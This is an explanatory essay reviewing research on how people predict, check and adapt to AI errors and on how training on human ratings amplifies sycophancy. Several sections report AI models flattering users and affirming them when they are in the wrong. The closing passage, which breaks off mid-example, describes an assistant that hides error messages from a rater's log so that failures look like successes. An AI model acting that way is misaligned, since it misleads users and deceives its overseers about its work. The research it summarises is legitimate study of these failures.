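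ChatGPT's flat record on the school problems is out of date, and it was never typical of all subjects. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the results of scientific experiments, finds that they are right more often on questions that people rate as easier and more feasible. These ratings predict the models' accuracy better than the models' own reports of difficulty do. Projecting human difficulty onto a model can therefore give a sensible first guess about a range of questions but still mislead about a particular one. It is safe to assume that a person who can define a metaphor can also recognise one, but *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) gives the example of a model that can define metaphors without reliably recognising them.

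Such mistakes matter because people act on them. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) used controlled simulations of grammar, travel and image-question tasks, and found that beliefs about the AI's accuracy were the strongest predictor of delegation. Those beliefs also carried over unevenly between kinds of task, so poor early performance on one could discourage users from delegating another that the model did well.

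### Checking a finished answer

Poor prediction would matter less if people caught the errors afterwards. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) looked for a safe range of difficulty, where models rarely err and people rarely miss the errors that remain. They tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on additions, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and practical tasks such as rearranging an agenda. They scored the difficulty of every item from 0 to 100, based on how often people thought an average person would fail it. In a separate study, participants marked the models' outputs as correct, incorrect or avoiding the question, or said they were unsure.

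Accuracy fell as difficulty rose, so people's sense of difficulty was again useful on average. But most of the models still failed on some very easy items, and participants often accepted wrong answers, even on items they could recognise as hard. Zhou and colleagues found a safe range of difficulty only for easy additions and for a wider span of anagrams. They attributed this to how easy both are to check. GPT-4 was almost always right on science questions up to medium difficulty, but people did not reliably catch its remaining errors.

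Newer models also made checking harder in one respect. They nearly always gave a plausible answer, whereas early models often produced something that was obviously not an answer, so a larger share of the newer models' failures could be found only by checking.

In the paper's results, GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on medium and hard items, with no clear gain on easy ones. The paper's title is easy to misread as a stronger claim. Andreas Kaltenbrunner, a researcher who commented for Science Media Centre Spain, for example, took the paper to show that larger models become less reliable on simpler questions.

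In a follow-up document, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues gave examples of similar failures in later models. OpenAI's o1-preview, for instance, unscrambled "electroluminescence" but turned "myyum" into "mummy" instead of "yummy", a mistake anyone can find by counting the letters. The researchers selected the examples by hand and the models are now old, so the examples don't show how common such failures were then or are today.

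Some of AI models' apparent failures on easy questions were human errors in the tests. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) re-examined older tests that models had nearly mastered and found that, on most of them, more than half of the recorded errors came from wrong answer keys or bad questions. After the researchers removed these, almost every model still made some mistakes on simple tasks.

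A model could help by declining to answer when it is likely to be wrong. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) found that the models it tested almost never do this, regardless of size or task difficulty. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) explains why developers can't simply filter out doubtful answers. On realistic factual questions, measures of a model's confidence typically rank a right answer above a wrong one about 70–85% of the time. In one example, cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% means discarding more than half of the correct answers.

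Explanations don't reliably help either. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people who read a model's explanations of its answers to multiple-choice questions generally thought it more accurate than it was. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) measures how well a model's justification helps a reader tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Across seven models and five tests, larger size and post-training greatly improved accuracy but left this measure unchanged or made it worse, particularly for wrong answers. Most of the readers were language models, backed up by a small human study.

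People still benefit from better models even if they catch the same share of errors as before. If they miss half of all errors, a model that errs 20% of the time leaves them with 10% wrong answers, and one that errs 5% of the time leaves them with 2.5%. They lose that benefit only if they check much less because the model is better.

How well people can assess AI depends on the kind of error as well as the subject. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) finds that both people and models have more trouble spotting a missing premise in a chain of reasoning than a contradiction or an invented fact. Readers can see a contradiction in the text, but to notice an omission they have to know what should have been there, which is why the bookkeeper's missing refunds were so easy to overlook.

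### Code, proofs and personal advice

Suppose a programmer asks a model for a login page and confirms that it accepts the right password and rejects a wrong one. If the code puts whatever a visitor types straight into a database command, an attacker can type part of a command and read other people's accounts. Testing the page with ordinary passwords won't reveal this flaw. The programmer's check shows that the page works but reveals almost nothing about whether it is secure. A user may therefore be able to judge one aspect of an output but not another, and a single thumbs-up covers both.

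Mathematical proofs come close to the opposite extreme. A proof assistant, such as Lean, is a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed rules. Once it accepts a proof, people can know that the conclusion holds without following the argument, even if nobody could have predicted that an AI model would find it. The program can't check whether the formal statement matches the theorem a mathematician wants, or whether that theorem is worth proving, so people still have to judge both. If the mathematician wants a theorem about all whole numbers and the formal version covers only even ones, the program will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

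Personal advice is the hardest to assess, because there may be no right answer to compare it with. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of a set of Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

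Cheng and colleagues then ran experiments with 2,405 participants. Some imagined themselves in a dilemma taken from such a post and read a reply that affirmed or criticised their actions. The other 800 recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a model set up to either affirm or criticise them. Across the experiments, participants rated the affirming replies about 9–15% higher in quality. In the live chats, those who were affirmed were about 25% more convinced they were in the right and about 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

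Participants preferred the affirming model and also had more faith in its competence, and they often described such models as "objective" or "fair". The preference could be a matter of taste, since someone who wants comfort isn't wrong to prefer a comforting reply, but the beliefs about competence and fairness can be false. In the imagined dilemmas, there was also an outside verdict that the person was at fault.

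The evidence from the live chats is weaker on this point, because nobody had heard the other side of the conflict. The high ratings there show what people reward, but not how often the advice was bad. Cheng and colleagues also had no neutral model for comparison, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as approval.

The affirming replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. This is another omission, and someone in the middle of a quarrel would find it hard to notice. Participants who believed a reply came from an AI rated it lower than those who believed a person had written it, but it swayed them just as much.

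### Automated graders have gaps too

Reward models tend to share the blind spots of the people they learn from, and training can exploit those blind spots. Graders that don't imitate human preferences are uneven in other ways. *What Do Claim Verification Datasets Actually Test?* (2026) finds that a grader's typical mistake depends on the field. Excessive caution accounted for 41% of one grader's errors on scientific claims, and faulty arithmetic for 43% of its errors on mathematical ones.

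*Variation in Verification* (2025) found that harder problems made language models worse at recognising correct answers but did not consistently affect how well they caught wrong ones. Part of the reason is that a model grading an answer may first work out its own for comparison. In 39% of the cases where models rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, the answer they had worked out contained a mistake.

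Combining several graders catches some errors that a single grader would miss. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to leading models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, while all the systems together caught 93. The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. Litvak didn't count false alarms, which would also accumulate with more graders.

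*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a study in which 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 points from human and AI reviews of 82 papers. The AI reviewers made more incorrect points than the top-rated human reviewer, though their correct points were more often significant and well supported. Pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of their points, compared with 3.1% for pairs of humans, so a second AI reviewer is likely to add less new criticism than a second human would.

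### Would experts with more time catch the errors?

Participants in many of these studies were members of the public with little time and little at stake. Zhou and colleagues list their reliance on non-experts as a limitation. One could reasonably object that a specialist with a free afternoon would do much better.

In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), people working under a time limit with a model's help scored 86% on a reading-comprehension test, still below the best result of human teams without a time limit. A security specialist would know to test a login page by typing a database command into it.

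An experiment with AI reviewers in *Counting the Bandages* (2026) suggests that reviewers miss many errors because they don't check the information that would expose them. The reviewers checked short briefs that contained planted wrong figures. When they overrated the system that had drafted the briefs, a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of cases instead of none. Reviewers corrected the wrong figure in all 20 reviews where they looked up a line that exposed it, and they had looked up no such line in any of the 16 reviews where an error got through. People may behave differently, but the result fits what happened with the BCG consultants, who worked faster with GPT-4 on the brand case and were more often wrong.

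Checking AI work also takes time. If a draft saves an hour and a full check takes an hour, the user ends up with no extra time, so in practice people check selectively. *Quick Build, Careful Check?* (2026) describes participants in hackathons (short programming contests) who preferred to review AI-written code in small pieces but accepted larger pieces with less scrutiny as the deadline approached. According to *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), a proper check in research may mean reading the original sources, consulting another expert or running an experiment, and it takes just as long when the AI's work turns out to be sound.

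People who check only some of an AI's outputs have to predict which ones are worth checking. In the mathematical model from *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a worker who overestimates the AI's success rate delegates more, and the quality of the work falls under a wider range of conditions. A worker who underestimates it avoids some of this harm but also misses some of the gains.

Expertise is also narrow. A specialist who finds a security flaw in a login page may not know that a monthly total should subtract refunds. People often ask AI for help outside their own field, where they are least able to check the answer.

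## How people change as they use AI systems

After six months of using an AI system, a person may have changed in how they use it, in their unaided skill, and in their beliefs and standards. A bookkeeper, for example, might now write "subtract refunds" in every request, be slower at writing a formula by herself, and think that a spreadsheet ought to look the way the assistant lays it out.

People who use AI systems can improve in some ways and decline in others. If someone who makes spreadsheets with an assistant gets better at writing requests but loses her own spreadsheet skills, her spreadsheets will keep looking better until the assistant is unavailable or wrong. These changes also affect different parts of the feedback loop. Better requests change the data that a developer collects, weaker skills could make errors harder to spot, and a shift in users' standards changes which responses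 get a thumbs-up.

### Learning how to ask

Image generators make it easy to see how people adapt, because the user types a description (a prompt), sees the pictures and tries again. In *Human Learning by Model Feedback*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2023) collected prompts that people had typed to the image generator Midjourney in a public channel in early 2023. The cleaned dataset contained 169,620 prompts from 30,394 users. They used software to group the prompts into threads, each a run of attempts at one picture. Midjourney answers a prompt with four images, and users can ask for a larger version of one they like. Users did this for a quarter of the prompts, which provided a rough signal of satisfaction.

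In the 645 threads with at least ten prompts, the prompts steadily grew longer, repeated more words, and became easier for GPT-2, an early language model, to predict. They also contained a growing share of what the researchers call "magic words", such as "8K" and "highly detailed", which add little to the description of a scene. People who started with short prompts tended to lengthen them, while those who started with long ones tended to shorten them, until both groups wrote prompts of about the same length.

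One explanation is that users notice what they left out and add it, which fits the longer prompts and more complex sentences. The other is that they drift towards wording that works better with the model, which fits the magic words, the repetition and the predictability. Don-Yehiya and colleagues think both are happening and don't try to say how much each contributes. The evidence for both is inconclusive. Users who were filling in missing detail might have chosen more concrete words, but the successful prompts were no more concrete than the others. Longer texts also tend to be more predictable, so the predictability may be due to length rather than to the model.

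The effects are also small. A classifier that saw only the prompt was right 58% of the time about whether the user had enlarged an image, compared with 50% for guessing.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues warn against uncritically using the enlarged images and their prompts as free preference data, because the prompts may partly reflect habits that users picked up from the model. Training on them could make the next model favour such prompts even more, putting newcomers who write plain English at a greater disadvantage. This is plausible, but the researchers didn't train a model to test it.

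In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) tested how much adapted wording improves results. They randomly assigned 1,893 people to use OpenAI's DALL-E 2, its successor DALL-E 3, or DALL-E 3 with GPT-4 silently rewriting the prompts. Participants didn't know which version they had. Each saw a target picture and made at least ten attempts to reproduce it, and the most successful fifth received triple pay.

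People using DALL-E 3 got closer to the target than people using DALL-E 2, by 0.0164 on a similarity scale, or about a fifth of a standard deviation. Their prompts were also 24% longer. When the researchers ran the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3, the scores rose by 0.0084, which is the gain from the better model alone. The remaining 0.0079, or 48% of the gain, came from the different prompts people wrote when using the better model. Those prompts had no detectable benefit when run on DALL-E 2.

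GPT-4's rewriting eliminated 58% of DALL-E 3's advantage. It often added unrequested details or subtly changed the meaning. It might do better on a task where the user would accept any attractive picture.

A better model needn't always draw more effort from its users, though. Jahani and colleagues also offer a simple model in which

quality = 1 − e^(−θsx)

where θ is the AI model's capability, s is the user's skill and x is the effort that goes into the prompt. If each unit of effort costs the user k, the best amount of effort is

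x = ln(θs/k) / (θs)

The paper states that the best effort rises with θ, but this is true only while θs is less than about 2.7 times k. Take a user with s of 1 and an upgrade that raises θ from 0.5 to 0.8. If k is 0.3, the best effort rises from about 1.0 to 1.2. If k is 0.1, it falls from about 3.2 to 2.6, because the better model gets close to the maximum with less help. The experiment offered a cash prize for precision, and people without a prize may well write shorter prompts as models improve.

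Newer data on the use of Anthropic's assistant Claude fits the idea that people get better at using AI with practice. In the *Anthropic Economic Index report*, Anthropic (2026) compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with more recent users, based on conversations from one week in February 2026. The longer-standing users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed. The gap was about 3 points when comparing conversations on the same narrow kind of task, and about 4 after also adjusting for the model, the purpose and the country. The longer-standing users also went back and forth with Claude more and were less likely to hand over a task with a single instruction.

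The comparison doesn't follow the same people over time, however. As Anthropic acknowledges, early adopters may have been more skilled from the start, and those who got poor results may have left. Claude also judged whether each conversation had succeeded, so experienced users may have scored higher simply because they write in a way that looks more successful to Claude. The DALL-E experiment is much stronger evidence that people adapt, though it covers only 25 minutes and two old image models.

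### When a more accurate update makes things worse

Users also learn where a system fails, which in Gans's model takes a lot of checking. An update can suddenly make that knowledge out of date. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) gives the hypothetical example of a doctor whose AI system predicts which patients will have to return to hospital. The system is right 95% of the time, and after a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then replaces it with a system that is right 98% of the time but makes its errors on elderly patients, and she continues to trust its predictions for them.

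To test this, the researchers built a game in which online workers sorted objects with an AI partner called Marvin. For each object, a worker could accept Marvin's verdict on whether it was defective, which earned 4 cents if the verdict was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. The worker could instead have the game compute the correct answer, which earned nothing. The researchers had assigned the correct answers at random, so workers couldn't become experts on the objects, but they could learn which kinds of object Marvin got wrong.

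A small example with the same payments shows how much it matters which objects Marvin gets wrong. Suppose 20 of every 100 objects are blue squares, and Marvin gets all of these wrong and everything else right. A worker who knows this accepts Marvin's answers on the other 80 and earns $3.20. An update then raises Marvin's accuracy from 80% to 85%.

| Marvin's errors in 100 objects | Accuracy | Earnings with old habits | Earnings after relearning |
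|---|---|---|---|
| 20 blue squares (before the update) | 80% | $3.20 | n/a |
| 15 of the blue squares | 85% | $3.20 | $3.40 |
| 15 red circles | 85% | $0.20 | $3.40 |

If the errors move to red circles, the worker who keeps the old habits accepts 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones, which comes to

65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents

If she needs 100 objects to notice and relearn, she loses $3.00 on them. She then earns only 20 cents more per 100 objects with the better model than she did with the old one, so she needs another 1,500 objects to make up the loss.

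Bansal and colleagues measure this with a compatibility score:

C = (cases that both models get right) / (cases that the old model got right)

An update that leaves errors only on blue squares has a C of 1. The one that moves them to red circles has a C of 65/80, or about 0.81. A developer who looked only at accuracy would see no difference between them.

In the actual game, workers judged 150 objects, and Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85% halfway through. Workers did better after a compatible update, but after an incompatible one they did worse than they would have with no update, because they had to learn the new pattern of errors. An incompatible update does more harm in the game than in much ordinary work, because the penalty for a wrong answer is steep and workers can't spot an error by looking at the object. A programmer with good tests would catch some of the new errors without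 having to learn where they were.

Real retraining can produce low values of C, the share of the old model's correct cases that the new model also gets right. The researchers trained simple models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, first on 200 examples and then on 5,000. The extra data improved overall performance every time, but C ranged from 0.76 down to 0.40, meaning that the new model got up to 60% of the old model's correct cases wrong.

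One proposal is to make an error count 1 + λ times as much in training if the old model got that case right, with λ chosen by the developer. A moderate λ improved compatibility somewhat with little loss of accuracy, while a high one made the new model noticeably less accurate. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) adjusted the training objective for individual users, which improved the trade-off between compatibility and accuracy by around 20% on average and by up to 300% for certain users. This variation makes sense because people who rely on the same system for different things can experience the same update quite differently.

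### Skill without the system

People who use AI systems can lose a skill, or never acquire it because the AI does the tasks they would have practised on. The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen during the examination.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland that began using AI in colonoscopies in late 2021. After introducing it, the centres used it only on some days. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the examinations without AI, they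 found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before the introduction and in 22.4% of 648 patients after.

A fall of 6 percentage points is large, but the study was observational and the two groups of patients differed. The later patients were slightly younger and included more men. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but other differences are harder to adjust for. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study nearly doubled. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the researchers also had no record of how long doctors spent looking, which can strongly affect what they find.

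Two other results make a simple loss of skill a less convincing explanation. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed, at 0.062 before the AI arrived and 0.063 after. And with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, also below the earlier 28.4%. If the system helped at all, one would expect the rate to rise. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have looked less carefully whether the system was on or off.

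A newer trial measured how doctors performed after they stopped using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table gives the share of examinations in which they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres (polyps are growths that may or may not be adenomas).

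| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group performed detectably better or worse after using the AI than before. This is reassuring but doesn't prove that no skill was lost. Every doctor went through the phases in the same order, and the inexperienced doctors reached the last phase an average of about a year and a half after the first, so ordinary learning over that time could have hidden a loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows for a modest decline.

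The two studies also tested different things. The Polish doctors were switching between days with AI and days without, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary and fade once the system is gone, which would make it more like relaxing one's attention than losing an ability. The experienced Norwegian doctors had also gained no measurable benefit from the AI, so they may never have relied on it much.

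A few other colonoscopy studies suggest that doctors learn from using AI. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who trained with AI later performed better colonoscopies, though the study is retrospective and covers only six doctors. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* treats a Japanese-led study by Okumura and colleagues as reassuring. According to Pedersen and colleagues, detection without AI held up over three years in that study, but ordinary learning over that time could again have affected the result. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of clinical deskilling only in the Polish study.

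### Practice that never happened

Experiments on learning can assign AI at random, which makes cause and effect much clearer. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people fraction problems to solve. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, already loaded with each solution, so they could get the answer by typing "answer?". After 12 problems the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more alone. People who had used the sidebar version solved 57% of these, compared with 74% for those who never had the AI.

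That gap was probably an overestimate. The researchers had excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but weak participants with the AI could meet this requirement by copying its answers. In a second experiment, they excluded people using a test taken before the AI was available. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, which is still statistically significant. The AI group also skipped more problems, 10% against 7%, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

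How people used the AI seems to matter a lot. In the second experiment, 61% of those with access said they mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people without AI. Those who ignored the AI solved 89%. Participants chose how to use the AI, so keener or more able people may have used it differently, although the groups scored about the same on the initial test.

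The session took about 15 minutes, and nobody was paid for correct answers. The study shows that having answers readily available can immediately reduce what people do alone. It can't show that months of use cause a larger loss. Part of the gap may also reflect annoyance at losing the sidebar.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes longer and more varied trials, which give mixed results. In a trial by Bastani and colleagues, about a thousand high-school students practised maths. Access to a plain GPT-4 tutor raised their practice scores by 48% but lowered their scores by 17% on a later exam taken without AI. A version that gave hints and withheld solutions raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable harm to exam scores. Other trials found clear benefits. In one by Contractor and Reyes with 211 people, access to an assistant raised later unaided test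 scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain remained a week later. In another, by Kumar and colleagues, people who practised empathic communication with an AI coach improved by about one standard deviation.

Fan thinks the most likely explanation is that people learn when they do the thinking and don't when the AI does it. This fits the pattern well, but the trials randomised access to a tool or its design, not how much thinking people did. The benefit in the coaching trial, for instance, might have come as much from good feedback as from the effort of practising.

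Data from outside the laboratory show the same split but can't establish its cause. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of a competitive programming site. Stronger signs of reliance on AI were associated with slower skill growth for most users, but not for those linked to the rosters of two elite contests. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked for AI help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute on their own, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't. Their scores while using the AI also overstated what they could do without it, so a manager or teacher who sees only assisted work could overestimate a person's unaided ability.

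Evidence from earlier technologies is partly reassuring. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) cites two large reviews of classroom studies in which calculators improved pupils' skills. It also cites research on pilots who flew with automation, which found that they kept most of their hand-flying skill but got worse at diagnosing failures and deciding what to do next. The pilots seem the closer comparison for someone who supervises AI, because most of that job is diagnosing failures.

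Even so, these studies mostly measured how well people did a task themselves, not how well they caught an AI's mistakes. Someone who can no longer write a formula will probably also be worse at spotting a bad one, but not necessarily. An editor, for example, may be good at finding faults in novels without being able to write a novel.

### Beliefs and standards

An AI system can also change what people think is true. Glickman and Sharot (2025), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, followed a small bias from people to an AI and back to people. Participants glimpsed a grid of 12 faces and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. They chose "sad" about 53% of the time, when 50% would have been correct. A neural network trained on their answers chose "sad" about 65% of the time.

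Training can enlarge a bias like this even when it works correctly. Suppose a grid is so ambiguous that 53% of people call it sad and 47% call it happy. A network that always gives the more likely answer will call it sad 100% of the time.

New participants then did the task. After giving each answer, they saw the network's answer and could change their own. Their share of "sad" answers rose from about 50% to about 56%. When people saw other people's answers, the bias did not grow in this way. In a related task, an accurate AI instead made people's judgements more accurate. In the experiment, the bias passed from people to the network and back to people only once. The experiment did not test whether the bias would keep growing if the network were retrained on the second group's answers, which would depend on how the retraining was done.

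The faces experiment is weak evidence that a slanted chatbot could slowly reshape its users' politics. Participants made snap judgements about something they had no stake in, and they repeatedly saw the network's answer. People already have views about economic policy, and the subject may rarely come up when they ask a chatbot about recipes or spreadsheets.

People may be easier to persuade when they have no settled view on a question or when they want to hear what the chatbot tells them. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, a single conversation with an affirming model left people more convinced that they were in the right in a quarrel.

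Standards are harder to study than opinions because people can't easily report what they now consider normal. Liu and colleagues suggest that using AI leads people to expect immediate answers, and that this is why they give up sooner when they lose access to it. That would be a change in standards, but the experiments measured skipped problems rather than expectations. Such a change would matter a good deal for training, since a user who expects a quick, confident answer may give a lower rating to a slower, more careful one.

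### How far the evidence goes

Of the changes in people's use of AI, their skills and their beliefs, the change in use is the best established. Randomised evidence shows that people reword their requests to suit a model within minutes, and the game with Marvin shows that they learn an AI's errors well enough that an update can cause them to make mistakes. There is good evidence that people learn less when a system gives them the answers, and equally good evidence that a different design can avoid this or even help them learn. The claim that experts lose existing skills is still mostly an inference from one disputed study. An AI's answers can clearly shift people's judgements within a single session, but it is only an inference that these shifts build up over months of ordinary use.

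Usage logs can't easily show how AI use affects people's own abilities. Fan notes that the big datasets cover millions of conversations but don't record what users can do without the assistant, while the trials that do measure this have at most about a thousand participants. A developer can therefore see users' sessions improve every month without knowing whether their unaided skills are improving or declining.

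## How training on human reactions changes a model

A thumbs-up records that somebody liked an answer, but not what they liked about it. Training on many such reactions makes a model's answers more like the approved ones, including in ways that raters never noticed or would not have wanted. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when such training makes a model more likely to agree with a user who is wrong.

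### When training makes a behaviour more common

Suppose the bookkeeper tells an assistant, wrongly, that refunds count as income. If she sent this message many times to a model that had not yet gone through RLHF, it might agree in 10% of its answers and correct her in the other 90%. RLHF shifts these shares towards answers with higher reward scores. If training finds the best possible balance between a high score and staying close to the starting model, the result is

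new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(βr) / Z

where r is the answer's reward and β is the optimisation pressure. (In the earlier formula for RLHF, β was the weight on staying close to the starting model. Here it is 1 divided by that weight, so a larger β means more pressure.) Z is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

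Now let g be 1 for answers that agree with the bookkeeper and 0 for the rest. Subtracting the old average of g from the new one gives

change in the share that agree = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Training therefore makes agreement more common if, among the starting model's answers to this message, agreement tends to occur with higher reward (strictly, with a higher value of e^(βr)). This is true even if agreement isn't the reason for the higher reward. If raters cared only about layout, and the agreeing answers happened to be laid out more clearly, agreement would still increase.

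In a simple case, every correcting answer earns a reward of 0, every agreeing answer earns 0.5, and β is 1. Training then multiplies the odds of agreement by e^0.5, or about 1.65. If the odds start at 10 to 90, or about 0.111, they rise to about 0.183, which means the share of agreeing answers grows from 10% to 15.5%. The table shows the same calculation for other levels of pressure, and for raters who favour correction by the same margin.

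| Optimisation pressure β | Share agreeing if agreement scores 0.5 higher | Share agreeing if agreement scores 0.5 lower |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 15.5% | 6.3% |
| 2 | 23.2% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 45.1% | 1.5% |
| 10 | 94.3% | 0.1% |

The effect also depends on how often the model agreed before training. If it had agreed only 0.1% of the time, a β of 1 would have raised this to 0.16%. Moderate training therefore adds little agreement when a model is already confident of the right answer.

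When rewards vary within each group of answers, the gap between the groups' average rewards determines whether agreement rises or falls only under weak training pressure. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 95% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5% are so charming that they score 5. Agreeing answers average 0.25. With β at 0.1, agreement falls from 10% to 9.4%, as the averages would suggest. With β at 1, it rises to 25.5%, because the weight e^(βr) is very large for the few charming answers. A developer who tested only light training could conclude that the reward was safe, then find that heavier training increased agreement.

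Developers can also use reward to influence which answers users see without changing the model's weights. In best-of-N selection, the model writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest reward. For example, a model might agree with the user 10% of the time and correct them otherwise. If every agreeing answer outscored every correction, choosing the best of ten answers would show the user an agreeing one 65% of the time.

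### How raters' preferences enter the reward

The reward gap comes from comparisons between answers. Reversing the earlier formula for a reward model gives

reward gap = ln(P / (1 − P))

where P is the share of comparisons in which the agreeing answer beats the correction. If P is 62%, the gap is about 0.5. So a fairly mild preference among raters is enough to produce the first column of results in the table. How far the model then moves depends on the pressure.

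Real answers vary, so Shapira and colleagues calculate this gap for each possible pair of an agreeing answer and a correction, then average the results. If the average is above zero, the reward model will on average score agreement higher. The average can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons. Suppose they beat nine out of ten corrections 60% of the time, but beat the tenth only 1% of the time. They win 54% of comparisons overall, yet the average gap is about −0.09, because the large negative gap for the tenth correction outweighs the small positive gaps for the other nine. This calculation assumes that the reward model can match raters' choices exactly. If it can't, the same bias still produces a gap when the bias is large enough compared with the model's errors.

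Collecting opinions from both sides of an argument doesn't remove this bias. One user may think a total is too high and another that it is too low. If raters prefer whichever answer supports the person asking, the model can learn to agree with both.

Raters may favour agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shared mistakes should be more common when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, as happens with a thumbs button. Shapira and colleagues therefore conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophantic models than ratings by independent annotators. They didn't test this, but their conjecture provides a mathematical reason for Lambert's suggestion that someone other than the user should rate the answers.

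Researchers tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding pressure from the user to factual questions with known answers. The user either tentatively suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, a model was instructed to write 64 answers that endorsed the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it, and public reward models scored all 128. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

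Correction therefore scored higher on most prompts, and on those the same training pressure should reduce sycophancy. As N grew in best-of-N selection, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement scored higher and fell on the others, as expected. This result is partly built into the test, since picking high-scoring answers favours whatever scores well, but it wasn't guaranteed, because the researchers had measured the gap on answers from a different model. Across the full set of prompts, the model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before.

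### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty, λ, from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a user's false belief. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

or zero if this comes out negative. Here m₁ is the average of e^(βr) among the starting model's agreeing answers, and m₀ is the same average among its corrections. In the simple example, λ is 0.5. This cancels the gap exactly, so the share of agreeing answers stays at 10%. In the example with a few charming answers and a β of 1, λ has to be about 1.12, even though the agreeing answers have the lower average reward.

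Of all the ways to keep agreement from rising, this penalty changes the result of ordinary RLHF the least. For a given prompt, it lowers the reward for every agreeing answer by the same amount, so those answers keep their order relative to one another, and so do the corrections. Calculating the penalty λ for each prompt would be impractical, so the researchers also derive a single penalty for all prompts that holds agreement steady on average.

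The penalty prevents an increase but leaves the original 10% in place. It also requires a program that can recognise agreement, including agreement that a model implies by omission. Training against an imperfect detector could teach the model to agree in ways that the detector misses. Someone also has to know that the user's belief is false. A textbook can settle how to treat refunds, but there may be no such reference for quarrels like those that Cheng and colleagues' participants described. Shapira and colleagues cite an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection. Shapira and colleagues didn't train a model with their own version, so it is unclear how much of RLHF's usefulness it preserves in practice.

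### When raters see only part of what happened

Raters can also reward a bad result because they can't see that it is bad. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses an assistant that installs software while the rater sees only a log. The assistant can add an instruction that hides error messages. If the log doesn't mention a program, the assistant either never tried to install it or hid the error when the installation failed.

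The numbers below are invented to show how this affects training. Half of all attempts succeed, and a success is worth 4. A failure with a visible error is worth −2, and a hidden failure is worth −3 because nobody knows to fix it. Doing nothing is worth 0. Let h be the rater's estimate of the probability that a silent log means a hidden failure.

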